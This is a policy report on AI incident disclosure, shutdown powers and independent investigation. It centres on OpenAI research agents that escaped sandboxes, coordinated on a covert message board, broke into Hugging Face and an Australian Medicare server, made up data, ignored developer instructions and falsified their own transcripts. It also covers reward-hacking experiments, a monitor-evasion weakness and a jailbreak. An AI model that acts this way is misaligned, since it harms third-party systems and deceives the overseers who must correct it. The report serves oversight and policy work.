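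OpenAI may have been right about the law. The Next Web points out that the Code's deadlines concern security breaches and serious harm, and that a wiki full of agents doesn't clearly count as either. But the wiki mattered mostly as evidence that the agents were using other people's systems in ways nobody had authorised, months before the July attack. OpenAI said in September that the agents had also set up the message board inside Artifactory without exploiting any vulnerability, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. A rule about security breaches would not have covered the board, although it was one of the earliest signs of trouble.

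The developer also controls when the reporting period starts. California counts from discovery of the incident, and the Code counts from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. This is fair to a company that could not have known sooner, but it also benefits one that doesn't look for incidents. If Anthropic had never searched its old transcripts, no deadline for its April incidents would have passed.

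A regulator has no easy way to check a report that nothing happened. At an Australian parliamentary hearing in October, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said the company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for breaches of Australian government websites like OpenAI's and found none, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. The committee had to take this useful information on trust.

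Lowering the threshold would bring in more reports, possibly far more than an agency could read. According to Information Age, OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about security incidents involving its agents, and a rule covering every odd action in training would produce many times that number. A more practical trigger would be an event that two people would classify the same way, such as an agent entering someone else's computer system without permission or reaching the internet from a test that was meant to be closed. Staff could apply either of these triggers on a weekend without deciding whether the event had raised the risk of a catastrophe.

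Agencies would also learn more if developers issued regular statements, even when they had no incident to report. A developer could state every quarter which records it searched, what it searched for and what it found, including when it found nothing.

Goodwin (2025) notes that the public can also file reports through California's channel, and New York's office must set up a similar one. Hugging Face could have filed in July, but it could not have named the developer until July 20. Employees are better placed to report, and SB 53 protects certain staff who raise safety concerns from retaliation. In the wiki episode, employees brought the incident to light by speaking to a news agency, which the reporting laws had not done.

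### OpenAI's disclosure framework

After the Reuters story, OpenAI promised rules for disclosing behaviour that falls short of a security breach, and it published them on September 16. The framework covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems, from development through deployment. An incident can qualify even if it caused no harm and is not part of a pattern, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. The framework is far broader than any of the three laws and would have covered both the wiki and the message board.

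Any employee can flag a suspected case. OpenAI's safety and alignment teams then decide whether it warrants disclosure, and assign it to one of three tracks, as Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe:

- **Ready for disclosure:** OpenAI publishes a report within six business days.
- **Minor investigation:** OpenAI publishes within 12 business days.
- **Larger investigation:** the process takes longer. This track is generally for complex cases that involve third parties.

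OpenAI may publish an initial notice before an investigation ends, though security, legal or responsible-disclosure obligations can delay the details. An employee who thinks the teams have wrongly decided against disclosure can appeal to senior leadership, but nobody outside the company takes part in the decision.

OpenAI released six reports with the framework, the earliest about an incident in October 2025. In one, a model failed to find the earnings data it needed, searched public code for other people's leaked access keys, tried to use disposable email accounts and finally made the data up. In another, an unreleased model in the Astra family used the summaries it kept of its own work to tell itself to ignore the developer's messages. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. According to CNA, the company said the reports did not cover all known cases or show how often such behaviour occurs.

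OpenAI has published details that no law required it to publish, and it has committed to deadlines that outsiders can check, though only in the cases it chooses to publish. Its only firm deadlines apply to the cases least likely to have a victim. CNA reports that the attack on Hugging Face would have gone on the slow track because it involved another company. It is reasonable to delay publication in such a case, since the victim may still be closing holes and publishing too early could help other attackers. But this doesn't justify delay in telling the victim or the government, which the framework's deadlines don't cover. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI was still working on ways to report incidents to the US government.

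### Warning the victims: the Medicare breach

When OpenAI released its six reports on September 16, a security team in Australia knew of a more serious case, but the Australian prime minister's office had not yet heard of it.

An internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from an Australian health agency, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system. On June 18 in the United States, early on June 19 in Australia, it found a way to run commands on the portal's server without a password and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages, which the minister responsible released in November.

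OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after the Hugging Face attack prompted a review of old runs. The company wrote to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on September 10. That was 12 weeks after the breach and 29 days after OpenAI had recorded it. Even California's 15 days, the longest of the American deadlines, would have run out on August 27. But none of the three regimes would clearly have applied, since nobody was hurt and the victim was in Australia.

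OpenAI sent its warning to an email address where the public can report security flaws. It described a "security vulnerability" and said the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created and read back a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

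The email arrived at 2:42 a.m. on a Thursday, and staff first saw it during a daily inbox check on Friday afternoon. They began to verify the flaw on Monday. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the email nine days after it arrived. The government's delay was much shorter than OpenAI's. Officials worried that the company would announce the breach before the government was ready to.

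Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on October 6. He said the company had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, Information Age reports. According to KBC, he said staff chose the address because they saw the breach as a technical matter and looked for a technical contact. Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not written to it.

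The second reason fits OpenAI's existing procedure. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) explains how the company reports flaws it finds in other people's software to its maintainers. A message to a security inbox is normal for such reports, and there is often time to verify the details. In the Medicare case, OpenAI's own agent had already used the flaw. The agency needed to check at once what the agent had taken or left behind, and ministers needed to know that a foreign company's AI had broken into a government system.

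Existing law did little to correct this. SB 53 lets officials pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and state agencies (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025), but it doesn't require anyone to tell the victim. Data-breach laws usually place the duty to notify on the organisation that held the data. In this case, that organisation did not know about the breach, and the company that knew had no equivalent duty.

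OpenAI says it now warns those affected even before it fully understands what happened, and that it monitors training runs in real time. According to KBC, this let it tell the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours, in the week before the hearing. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches, which the Australian government is considering.

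A duty to warn victims should have its own deadline, separate from the one for reporting to government and much shorter than the time needed to find a cause. The first message can be brief, but it should state plainly that the developer's model entered the recipient's system, when, which accounts and addresses it used, and whether it has stopped. The developer should telephone the victim's security team and tell the national cyber security agency at the same time, because an email may go unread for a day and a half. Governments can make this easier by publishing one phone number that someone answers at night and deciding in advance which officials need to be told.

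## Stopping the model

Warning a victim helps it defend itself, but the agents can move on to other targets until someone who controls the model stops them. An official who hears that a developer has "shut down" a model should ask what that means, because the developer may have ended one run and left thousands of others running, or it may have locked away every copy of the weights.

### What a shutdown can mean

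*Deployment Corrections* (2023), by Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams, was an early attempt to set out the options. They drew on cybersecurity incident response to describe measures a developer could take after releasing a model, from restricting particular users or features to withdrawing the model altogether. They advised developers to keep control over access, have a team ready, and agree with customers in advance that such measures might be necessary.

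Their framework still suits a released model that people reach through the developer's own service. It is less useful for an incident like the July attack, because most of the agents involved ran on a model with no outside users to restrict. OpenAI had to act inside its own research systems, and the list should include those steps too.

| Action | Who can do it | How fast | What it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
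| End one run | The developer's staff or an automatic monitor; for a released model, also the user | Almost at once if a monitor does it; on July 19, OpenAI's staff started more than five hours after the alert | One piece of work, which may be legitimate |
| Block a task | The developer | About a day for OpenAI to block ExploitGym everywhere | All work of that kind, while the model can still do everything else |
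| Cut network access | Whoever runs the computers; a victim can block connections on its own side | Quick for a known connection, slow if responders must find every route | Software installation and any work that needs outside data |
| Withdraw the model from users | The developer for its own service, resellers for theirs | The same day, in the case of Claude Fable 5 | Every product built on the model |
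| Lock the weights | Whoever holds the copies | Days: OpenAI was still finding copies ten days after the alert | Research on the model, including research into the incident |
| Halt training | The developer | Six days after the alert for the model behind the attack | Future models, and safety work that depends on the same runs |

Developers are starting to automate the smallest of these steps. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes monitors that check the reasoning and actions of Astra, its newest model, and stop activity that looks unauthorised. ChatGPT users may get a chance to review the action and continue, but if another company's software is calling the model directly, the task stops. OpenAI warns that the monitors will sometimes interrupt legitimate work. An automatic stop may also fail. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* mentions an OpenAI agent that ignored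 a kill switch until someone stopped it by hand, but it gives no date or details, so this is weak evidence.

Ending a run leaves behind whatever the agent built, and later agents can use it. On July 19, agents running a different internal model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory, and used them to regain administrator access. Early on July 20, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages.

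### OpenAI's containment, July 19 to July 29

OpenAI's responders dealt with the task first. They began stopping the ExploitGym runs on July 19 and blocked the test entirely on July 20. They also initially denied the research sandboxes all outbound network access, and later removed Artifactory from them. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company also paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. These measures interrupted much research unrelated to the attack.

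Stopping the model took longer. By July 23, staff had reported that every workload using the family of internal models was shut down, and OpenAI had locked the weights. On July 25, the company stopped all training and inference (running a trained model) related to the main model and models derived from it. On July 29, it shut down one more checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training) from the same family, which had been receiving little traffic.

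The July 23 report was therefore incomplete, and OpenAI did not shut down the last model in the family until six days later. On July 28, the day before that shutdown, OpenAI said publicly that it had deactivated and encrypted the prototype. That may have been true of the prototype itself, but few readers would have guessed that a related checkpoint was still available. OpenAI disclosed the extra checkpoint in its technical report four weeks later and has not linked it to any harm.

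A developer can lock only the copies it knows about. Training produces checkpoints, which researchers copy, train further and use to teach other models, so one model can lead to many files with different names in different places. Responders who look for activity are most likely to miss a copy that hardly anyone uses, although it may be just as capable as the busy ones. Staff can avoid this by recording each copy when they make it, including which checkpoint it came from, where it is, who can open it, and which jobs have loaded it.

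Nobody outside OpenAI could have known that a checkpoint was missing from the count, because a copy with little traffic may leave no trace on anyone else's systems. If an agency had ordered a shutdown on July 20, OpenAI could have confirmed it on July 23, probably in good faith, and the agency could have closed the matter. To check the confirmation, the agency would have had to compare OpenAI's inventory with a second set of records, such as the cluster's logs of which weights each job had loaded. A cloud company that rents computers to a developer could confirm that machines were idle, but it might not know which model had been running on them.

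An agency should also be careful about ordering a developer to destroy weights, because investigators may later need to reproduce the model's behaviour. OpenAI moved the checkpoints into restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys, but it can still reopen the locked model.

### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI's on-call staff looked into the June 27 alert and let the run continue. Under a rule the company announced in August, staff who receive a serious enough alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can show that nothing is wrong.

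OpenAI's automated monitors look for activity such as unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning. The most severe alerts, such as a likely breach of a critical security boundary, page the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If those teams cannot prove within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they should pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically when nobody answers the page, and eventually wants severe alerts to trigger a shutdown without any human decision.

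If both steps take the full time, an agent could keep going for about an hour. On July 19 the agents read OpenAI's stored secrets less than three hours after the alert. A pause half an hour after the alert would have prevented this if staff had classed the alert as severe and had a quick way to stop the runs. In late August OpenAI was still building the tool to let responders halt tests across the company.

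The rule also depends on the monitors noticing the activity. OpenAI says its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But it also says it used hindsight from its investigation to improve the monitor's detection of this kind of behaviour, so the result is weaker evidence of how the system would handle an unfamiliar incident. METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

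OpenAI estimates that monitoring on this scale adds roughly 20 percent to the computing used for the activity it covers. The company requires it for any use of Astra with tools, and for training and tests that involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. No outside body enforces the rule or checks whether staff follow it.

### The training pauses of August and September

OpenAI announced a larger stop on August 18. For two weeks it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing well, on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. The reasons were the July attack and evidence that Astra might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human help.

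No government is known to have ordered OpenAI to delay its Astra model. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) quotes a White House official as saying the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plan. Axios also notes that in February Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities outran its controls.

The September pause covered reinforcement learning and OpenAI's internal use of its frontier models. It followed an incident in which a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then had teams of agents attack its own defences, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* describes. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services, escaped their sandboxes and reached the live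 internet. OpenAI made repairs and resumed on October 1.

These results came only weeks after OpenAI had strengthened its research systems and restarted its largest run, so the August work had left weaknesses that its own agents could find. OpenAI says the agents found no route to the internet that they could trivially use while hiding from its monitors, which is some reassurance. It announced the restart on October 23, three weeks after the models had begun running again, and during that time anyone relying on its public statements would not have known that the pause was over.

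### Withdrawing a released model: Claude Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Three days later, Anthropic suspended both for every user because of an order the US Department of Commerce had issued on national security grounds, according to *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026).

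The order applied export controls that required Anthropic to block only foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using the models. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore cut off everyone, including Americans.

The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards with certain prompts. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same code. Anthropic had an interest in making the problem look small, but anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison.

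The government lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. When it blocks a request, Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, answers instead.

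A developer can do the same for a whole service with a rollback, which sends all its traffic to an earlier version. A rollback can be quick if the earlier version is still running, but it won't help if both versions have the same flaw, and customers' software may rely on something only the newer version can do.

A withdrawal also has to cover the model's resellers. Anthropic restored its own services first and said access through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft would follow as quickly as possible. An agency ordering a withdrawal should send the order to each company that serves the model and ask each to confirm. Anthropic says it cannot switch off the Pentagon's copy of Claude, so withdrawing that copy would require an order to the Pentagon.

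Some defenders lost access. A group of US organisations got Mythos 5 back on June 26, two weeks after losing it. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so most customers could probably return to what they had used the week before. Withdrawing a model that hospitals or banks had been using in their work for a year would be much more disruptive, and an agency would have to weigh that harm against the danger of leaving the model running.

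### Which governments can order a stop

The European Union has the clearest legal power to stop a model. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to tell a provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it under Article 93 of the AI Act. The Act calls this a "request", but the Commission can fine a provider that refuses. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider.

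Article 93 is much less useful against an internal model, since there is nothing to withdraw from the market. The Commission can also demand measures to reduce a systemic risk, but only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern, and that evaluation is hard to do while agents are breaking into someone's servers. OpenAI could dispute whether the Act applies at all, as with the reporting duties.

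The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, as lawyers at Cravath, Swaine & Moore explain in Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). But the Fable 5 order shows that the government can use export controls to force a model off the market within a day. Such an order restricts who may access a model, so it would probably not have stopped OpenAI's agents in July, because OpenAI was running the model itself.

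The UK has no equivalent law for frontier models. Its AI Security Institute tests them by agreement with developers and cannot order a company to withdraw one. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations, but only for an emergency that threatens serious damage in the UK. Ministers would have trouble enforcing those regulations against computers in another country.

American lawmakers and companies have proposed several new powers. The best known proposal is the AI Kill Switch Act, which was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill would require large developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day.

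Sponsors introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, but the bill would not have covered that attack. It applies to systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The timing may explain the gap, since the draft text is time-stamped July 13, eight days before OpenAI's admission.

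Anthropic's draft bill, as Tom's Hardware describes it, would have outside evaluators tell the Commerce Department if a model risks causing mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. Commerce would then ask a federal judge to halt the model's release, and no other federal agency could order a halt. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a stricter bill. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that it would create a federal AI department with the power to order dangerous systems disconnected or disabled.

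California may act sooner than Congress. Governor Gavin Newsom has presented a state report that recommends emergency powers to disable dangerous models, according to *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. The state would step in only when the developer could not or would not act, and its order would stay in force during an appeal. However, the report says the state would struggle to disable copies already on independent servers.

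| Power | Status | Who would give the order | Would it have reached OpenAI's internal model in July? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | In force; enforceable since August 2, 2026 | The Commission | Doubtful, even if it had been enforceable |
| US export controls | In force; used against Fable 5 in June | The Commerce Department | Probably not |
| AI Kill Switch Act | In committee | The Department of Homeland Security | No |
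| Anthropic's draft bill | Draft | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Probably not; it concerns releases and much greater harm |
| Sanders–Casar bill | In committee | A new AI department | Possibly; it covers development as well as release |
| California's proposal | Recommendation | The state | Possibly, if officials had judged the danger grave enough |

Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warns that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would order a model stopped, what the order would switch off and when it would be justified. An agency would also need to know whether the developer had obeyed. If the model had been released, officials could try to use it from ordinary accounts and ask each reseller whether it was still serving the model. If the model was internal, they would need the developer's inventory, job logs and access records for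 the encryption keys.

Article 92 of the EU AI Act gives the Commission a basis for some checks on shutdown, because it can demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. The California report recommends that independent technical bodies regularly test developers' shutdown procedures. One useful test would be to hide an extra copy of a harmless model in the developer's systems, order the model shut down, and see whether the staff find the copy.

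## Investigating the cause from inside the company

After stopping a model, the developer needs to know why it misbehaved before running it again. OpenAI skipped this step when it restarted its hacking tests on July 7.

A root cause is a condition that, if removed, would have prevented the incident. The July attack has several possible root causes. OpenAI's network had a flaw that let the agents out, and many of the tasks in the test had no legitimate solution. OpenAI's training may also have taught the agents to look for a way round any obstacle. Repairing the flaw would have prevented this attack, but if the training is at fault, agents will keep looking for other flaws. Outsiders can sometimes find a network flaw from a victim's logs, but they can't examine a training run unless the company gives them access or the law requires it to.

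### METR's standard for an investigation

METR published a standard for these investigations on July 28, the day before it agreed on terms with OpenAI. According to The Decoder, METR wants developers to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it.

One part of the investigation establishes what happened, including which models took part, under what conditions, with which safeguards switched on, and how the agents' reasoning changed. It also covers whether the agents deceived people or colluded with each other, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. The other part looks for the cause by examining whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would remove what caused it.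 METR thinks all this could take weeks or months, though a narrower first investigation could give the public basic facts sooner.

Investigators need a complete set of transcripts to see what the agents did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's July search of about 141,000 runs missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Staff noticed the missing set in August while assembling data METR had requested for its inquiry into Anthropic, and it contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

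Running the model again helps investigators interpret a transcript. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a stranger's computer during a hacking exercise. Anthropic later questioned the model about the computer. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that the model called it a target built for the exercise 79 percent of the time and a real machine that was part of the exercise 21 percent of the time. The model never said that the computer probably belonged to an unrelated organisation. This is weak evidence that the model was mistaken rather than pretending, because its later answers may not match its reasoning at the time. Investigators can get stronger evidence by repeating the original task and changing one condition at a time.

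Investigators need the training data and reward settings to find out where a tendency came from. Anthropic has tested one possible source, reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without properly doing the task. According to *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (2026), an article on the Japanese technology news site @IT, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 of its real training environments that allowed or had already produced reward hacking. In simulations, the model then tried to escape its sandbox, attack other people's systems and alter its own reward function. Neither the same model before this training nor Anthropic's released models behaved as dangerously.

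That experiment shows that flawed rewards can produce this kind of behaviour, but not that they caused Claude's break-ins, because Anthropic chose the environments for their flaws and used them in a concentrated dose. Anthropic does not claim that reward hacking is the only cause. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to the models' tendencies to interpret evidence to suit what they already believe and to take harmful actions to finish a narrow task.

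### What METR and Redwood agreed to investigate

METR and Redwood's inquiry at OpenAI was an early test of this standard. The team was Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist.

| | METR's standard | The inquiry at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board |
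| Models | Freedom to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model that made up about 95 percent of the agents |
| Training | Automated searches of the training data, and ablation tests for the deepest work | Out of scope |
| Staff | Interviews | Nine researchers, questioned in some depth |
| Time | Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on the premises, over three visits |

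The two sides agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and had OpenAI used them internally or only for testing? Did it intend to release them?
2. What prompts and instructions did the agents have?
3. In what order did the agents take their main actions?
4. How did the agents reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did the agents try to conceal what they were doing?
6. Did the agents collaborate significantly, and how?
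7. Did the test itself, ExploitGym, contribute to the misbehaviour?

METR says the first six closely resemble questions in its own standard, and that OpenAI asked for the seventh. The parties agreed to leave everything else out, including:

- whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern;
- whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances;
- how the behaviour arose in training and how OpenAI could correct it;
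- whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective;
- how far the agents had compromised computer systems;
- whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were good enough.

OpenAI also set the period the investigation covered, June 26 to July 13. That left out the message boards that agents had been using in training since May, as well as their later takeover of one of OpenAI's research clusters. The team did not look for victims beyond Hugging Face and the systems the agents had broken into on the way there.

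The question about a wider pattern was a serious omission. METR had published a report in May on 44 incidents in which agents from the major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. An investigator would want to know whether the July attack was an extreme case of this common behavior or something new.

Because training was out of scope, the only agreed question about the cause of the behaviour concerned ExploitGym. The team found that the test had contributed. Its creators estimate that agents can't exploit 30 to 40 percent of the target programs in the intended way. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and many tried to download other versions of the software. That led them to Artifactory and then to the message board.

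This explains why the agents wanted to cheat, but not why so many were willing to break into another company to do it. As a partial answer, one OpenAI researcher told the team that agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might be why they accepted assignments from one another. The team could not pursue this because it concerned training.

*Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests another explanation. OpenAI was training several models while a message board was active, and the author thinks this created a feedback loop of bad behaviour. For example, if agents earned rewards with answers from the board, training would have encouraged later versions to use it. To test this, investigators would need to compare the reward records from May onwards with the agents' messages. The author doubts that the public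 will ever learn what happened inside OpenAI.

### Checking whether the data was complete

OpenAI first planned a single two-day visit, starting on the evening of July 29. The team began with about 80 transcripts and some 150,000 entries from the message board. When they asked for more, OpenAI supplied around 200 further transcripts and a copy of about 1.2 million board entries, most of them fragments of files. The copy arrived late on the last day. The team wrote in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions.

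On August 3 the investigators sent OpenAI a proposal for the broader data that would show whether they had seen all the relevant activity. They also offered to continue without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI accepted this second offer, saying it would need substantial extra time to assemble the data, and invited them back for August 5 and 6.

On that visit the team tested their data by picking 100 messages at random from the board and trying to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the Hugging Face attack, and the team could find the author of only three in their transcripts. They told OpenAI that they were probably seeing a minority of the activity. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample, agreed, and estimated that the team was seeing roughly 30 percent.

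OpenAI invited the team back for August 15 and 16 and gave them about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time staff had chosen the transcripts with a simple search for any ExploitGym agent that had interacted with the main message board. The team repeated their test and traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that had written them. They linked six more to an agent in the set or to a script it had left running. From this they estimated that they had a little over 90 percent of the board activity between July 7 and 13. Much of the rest was missing because sandbox resets had wiped the latest part of agents' records or because some transcripts ended early.

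The extra data changed the findings as well as the team's confidence in them. The team did not learn until the third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, making it look as though they had run a different command. The team found this in 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of the total, and every case they found was a small test. If the team had stopped after the second visit, it would have relied on transcripts without knowing that agents could falsify them.

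OpenAI deserves credit for confirming that its data was inadequate and for supplying more. But it did so voluntarily, and the team could not compel it to provide the wider data when they first asked. Other investigators can use the team's test whenever they have two sets of records that should match, such as transcripts and network logs. This is a much better check than asking the company whether it has handed over everything.

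One weakness of the test is that both sets of records came from OpenAI. By July 19, agents had gained administrator access to a cluster running Artifactory, so they could have altered or deleted messages before staff copied the message board on July 20. The team thought this unlikely but could not rule it out, because they had no transcripts from those days. They relied on OpenAI's assurance that nobody had redacted the transcripts they did have, and they saw no sign of redaction.

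### Working inside OpenAI

The team had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to ask for each dataset. Some information was unavailable. For example, the transcripts did not give times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them in the time available. The team estimated the times from moments when an agent happened to check a clock. OpenAI retrieved the exact times of 20 actions so the team could test this method.

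Locking away the internal model ruled out the experiments most likely to identify a cause. The team could not test whether the same agents would still attack outside systems if given solvable tasks or denied the message board. The team could run GPT-5.6 Sol, but few of the agents had used it. OpenAI could have kept the internal model closed to general research while letting investigators submit agreed tests for staff to run on an isolated machine. This would at least have shown whether the behaviour was reproducible.

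The team needed a great deal of computing power because AI agents read most of the transcripts. Its $400,000 of free credits came to about $67,000 a day. OpenAI also raised the limit on how much text the team could process, from 40 million tokens (fragments of words) a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the third. As at Hugging Face, safety filters initially interfered with reading the logs, until OpenAI gave the team a version of the model without the filters. A government team would have to arrange all this in advance or ask the developer for the same favours.

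The team worked on OpenAI's premises, which protected the company's secrets but meant they couldn't take the data with them when they went home to write. In one footnote, they say they can't be sure which agent prompted the search for Hugging Face credentials, because they were off the premises when they added that detail. They also did not repeat some of the earlier analysis on the final dataset.

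Developers have reason to be cautious about letting data leave the company. METR reports that in March 2026 attackers stole one of its access keys for public models and ran up substantial charges. In May attackers tried and failed to reach internal data through a service that METR had accidentally left exposed. METR called these incidents near misses and spent more on security afterwards. Longer stays on the developer's premises would give investigators more time with the data without moving it.

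### OpenAI's power to edit the report

OpenAI agreed at the outset that the team could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other information that was not already public. The team and OpenAI tried to agree on wording that told readers where OpenAI had removed information. The team could also state at the top of the report whether important information was missing, and they wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions "except where explicitly noted".

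Some of the noted removals matter for finding the cause. OpenAI removed details of how it had trained and used the internal model. The team quoted more than 100 passages of raw chain of thought in its private report to OpenAI but could include only 30 in the public version, so it paraphrased others. OpenAI also commented on the draft's structure, emphasis and tone, and the team made changes in response.

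The team also disclosed in a footnote that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outside researchers after future incidents. This affected some of their decisions while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They say they still stand by their substantive claims and conclusions.

Readers can't tell which passages those decisions softened, but the admission is useful because any investigator who depends on invitations faces the same pressure. METR did not take payment from OpenAI and says that donations fund its work. It used the free credits for the investigation itself, so they were hardly a reward. But METR relies on developers for model access in its other research, and a developer that dislikes a report can refuse the next request without giving a reason.

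A company with the right to redact an outside review may use it heavily or not at all. Anthropic could have cut any passage from METR's review of part of its August risk report, or blocked publication, but did neither, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that in November, however, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*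 (2026).

An investigator needs details of how a model was trained to explain misbehaviour that began in training, but these details are often commercially valuable. A company that removes them from a report may sincerely be protecting trade secrets, but the public cannot then judge the cause. A regulator could reduce this problem by receiving the full report in confidence.

### The comparison with air accidents

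Some readers objected that no other industry would call this inquiry independent, and asked for something closer to an air-accident investigation. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) runs those investigations. It has the legal power to demand evidence, chooses its own questions, and publishes findings that the manufacturer cannot edit. The manufacturer still takes part, because the NTSB needs its engineers and data to understand the aircraft.

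OpenAI's help was therefore normal for a technical investigation. The larger difference from an NTSB investigation is that OpenAI also had a say in the questions, set the dates, selected the transcripts and could remove text. METR and Redwood had to stop when the evidence pointed to training, whereas an NTSB investigator who suspected a design fault had caused a crash could examine the design.

A voluntary inquiry has advantages. The team was inside OpenAI nine days after the company linked its agents to the attack, while OpenAI's investigation was still under way, and found its staff forthcoming. People may speak less freely to an investigator with legal powers. No American agency was ready to do the same work, so the practical alternative in July was for OpenAI to investigate itself.

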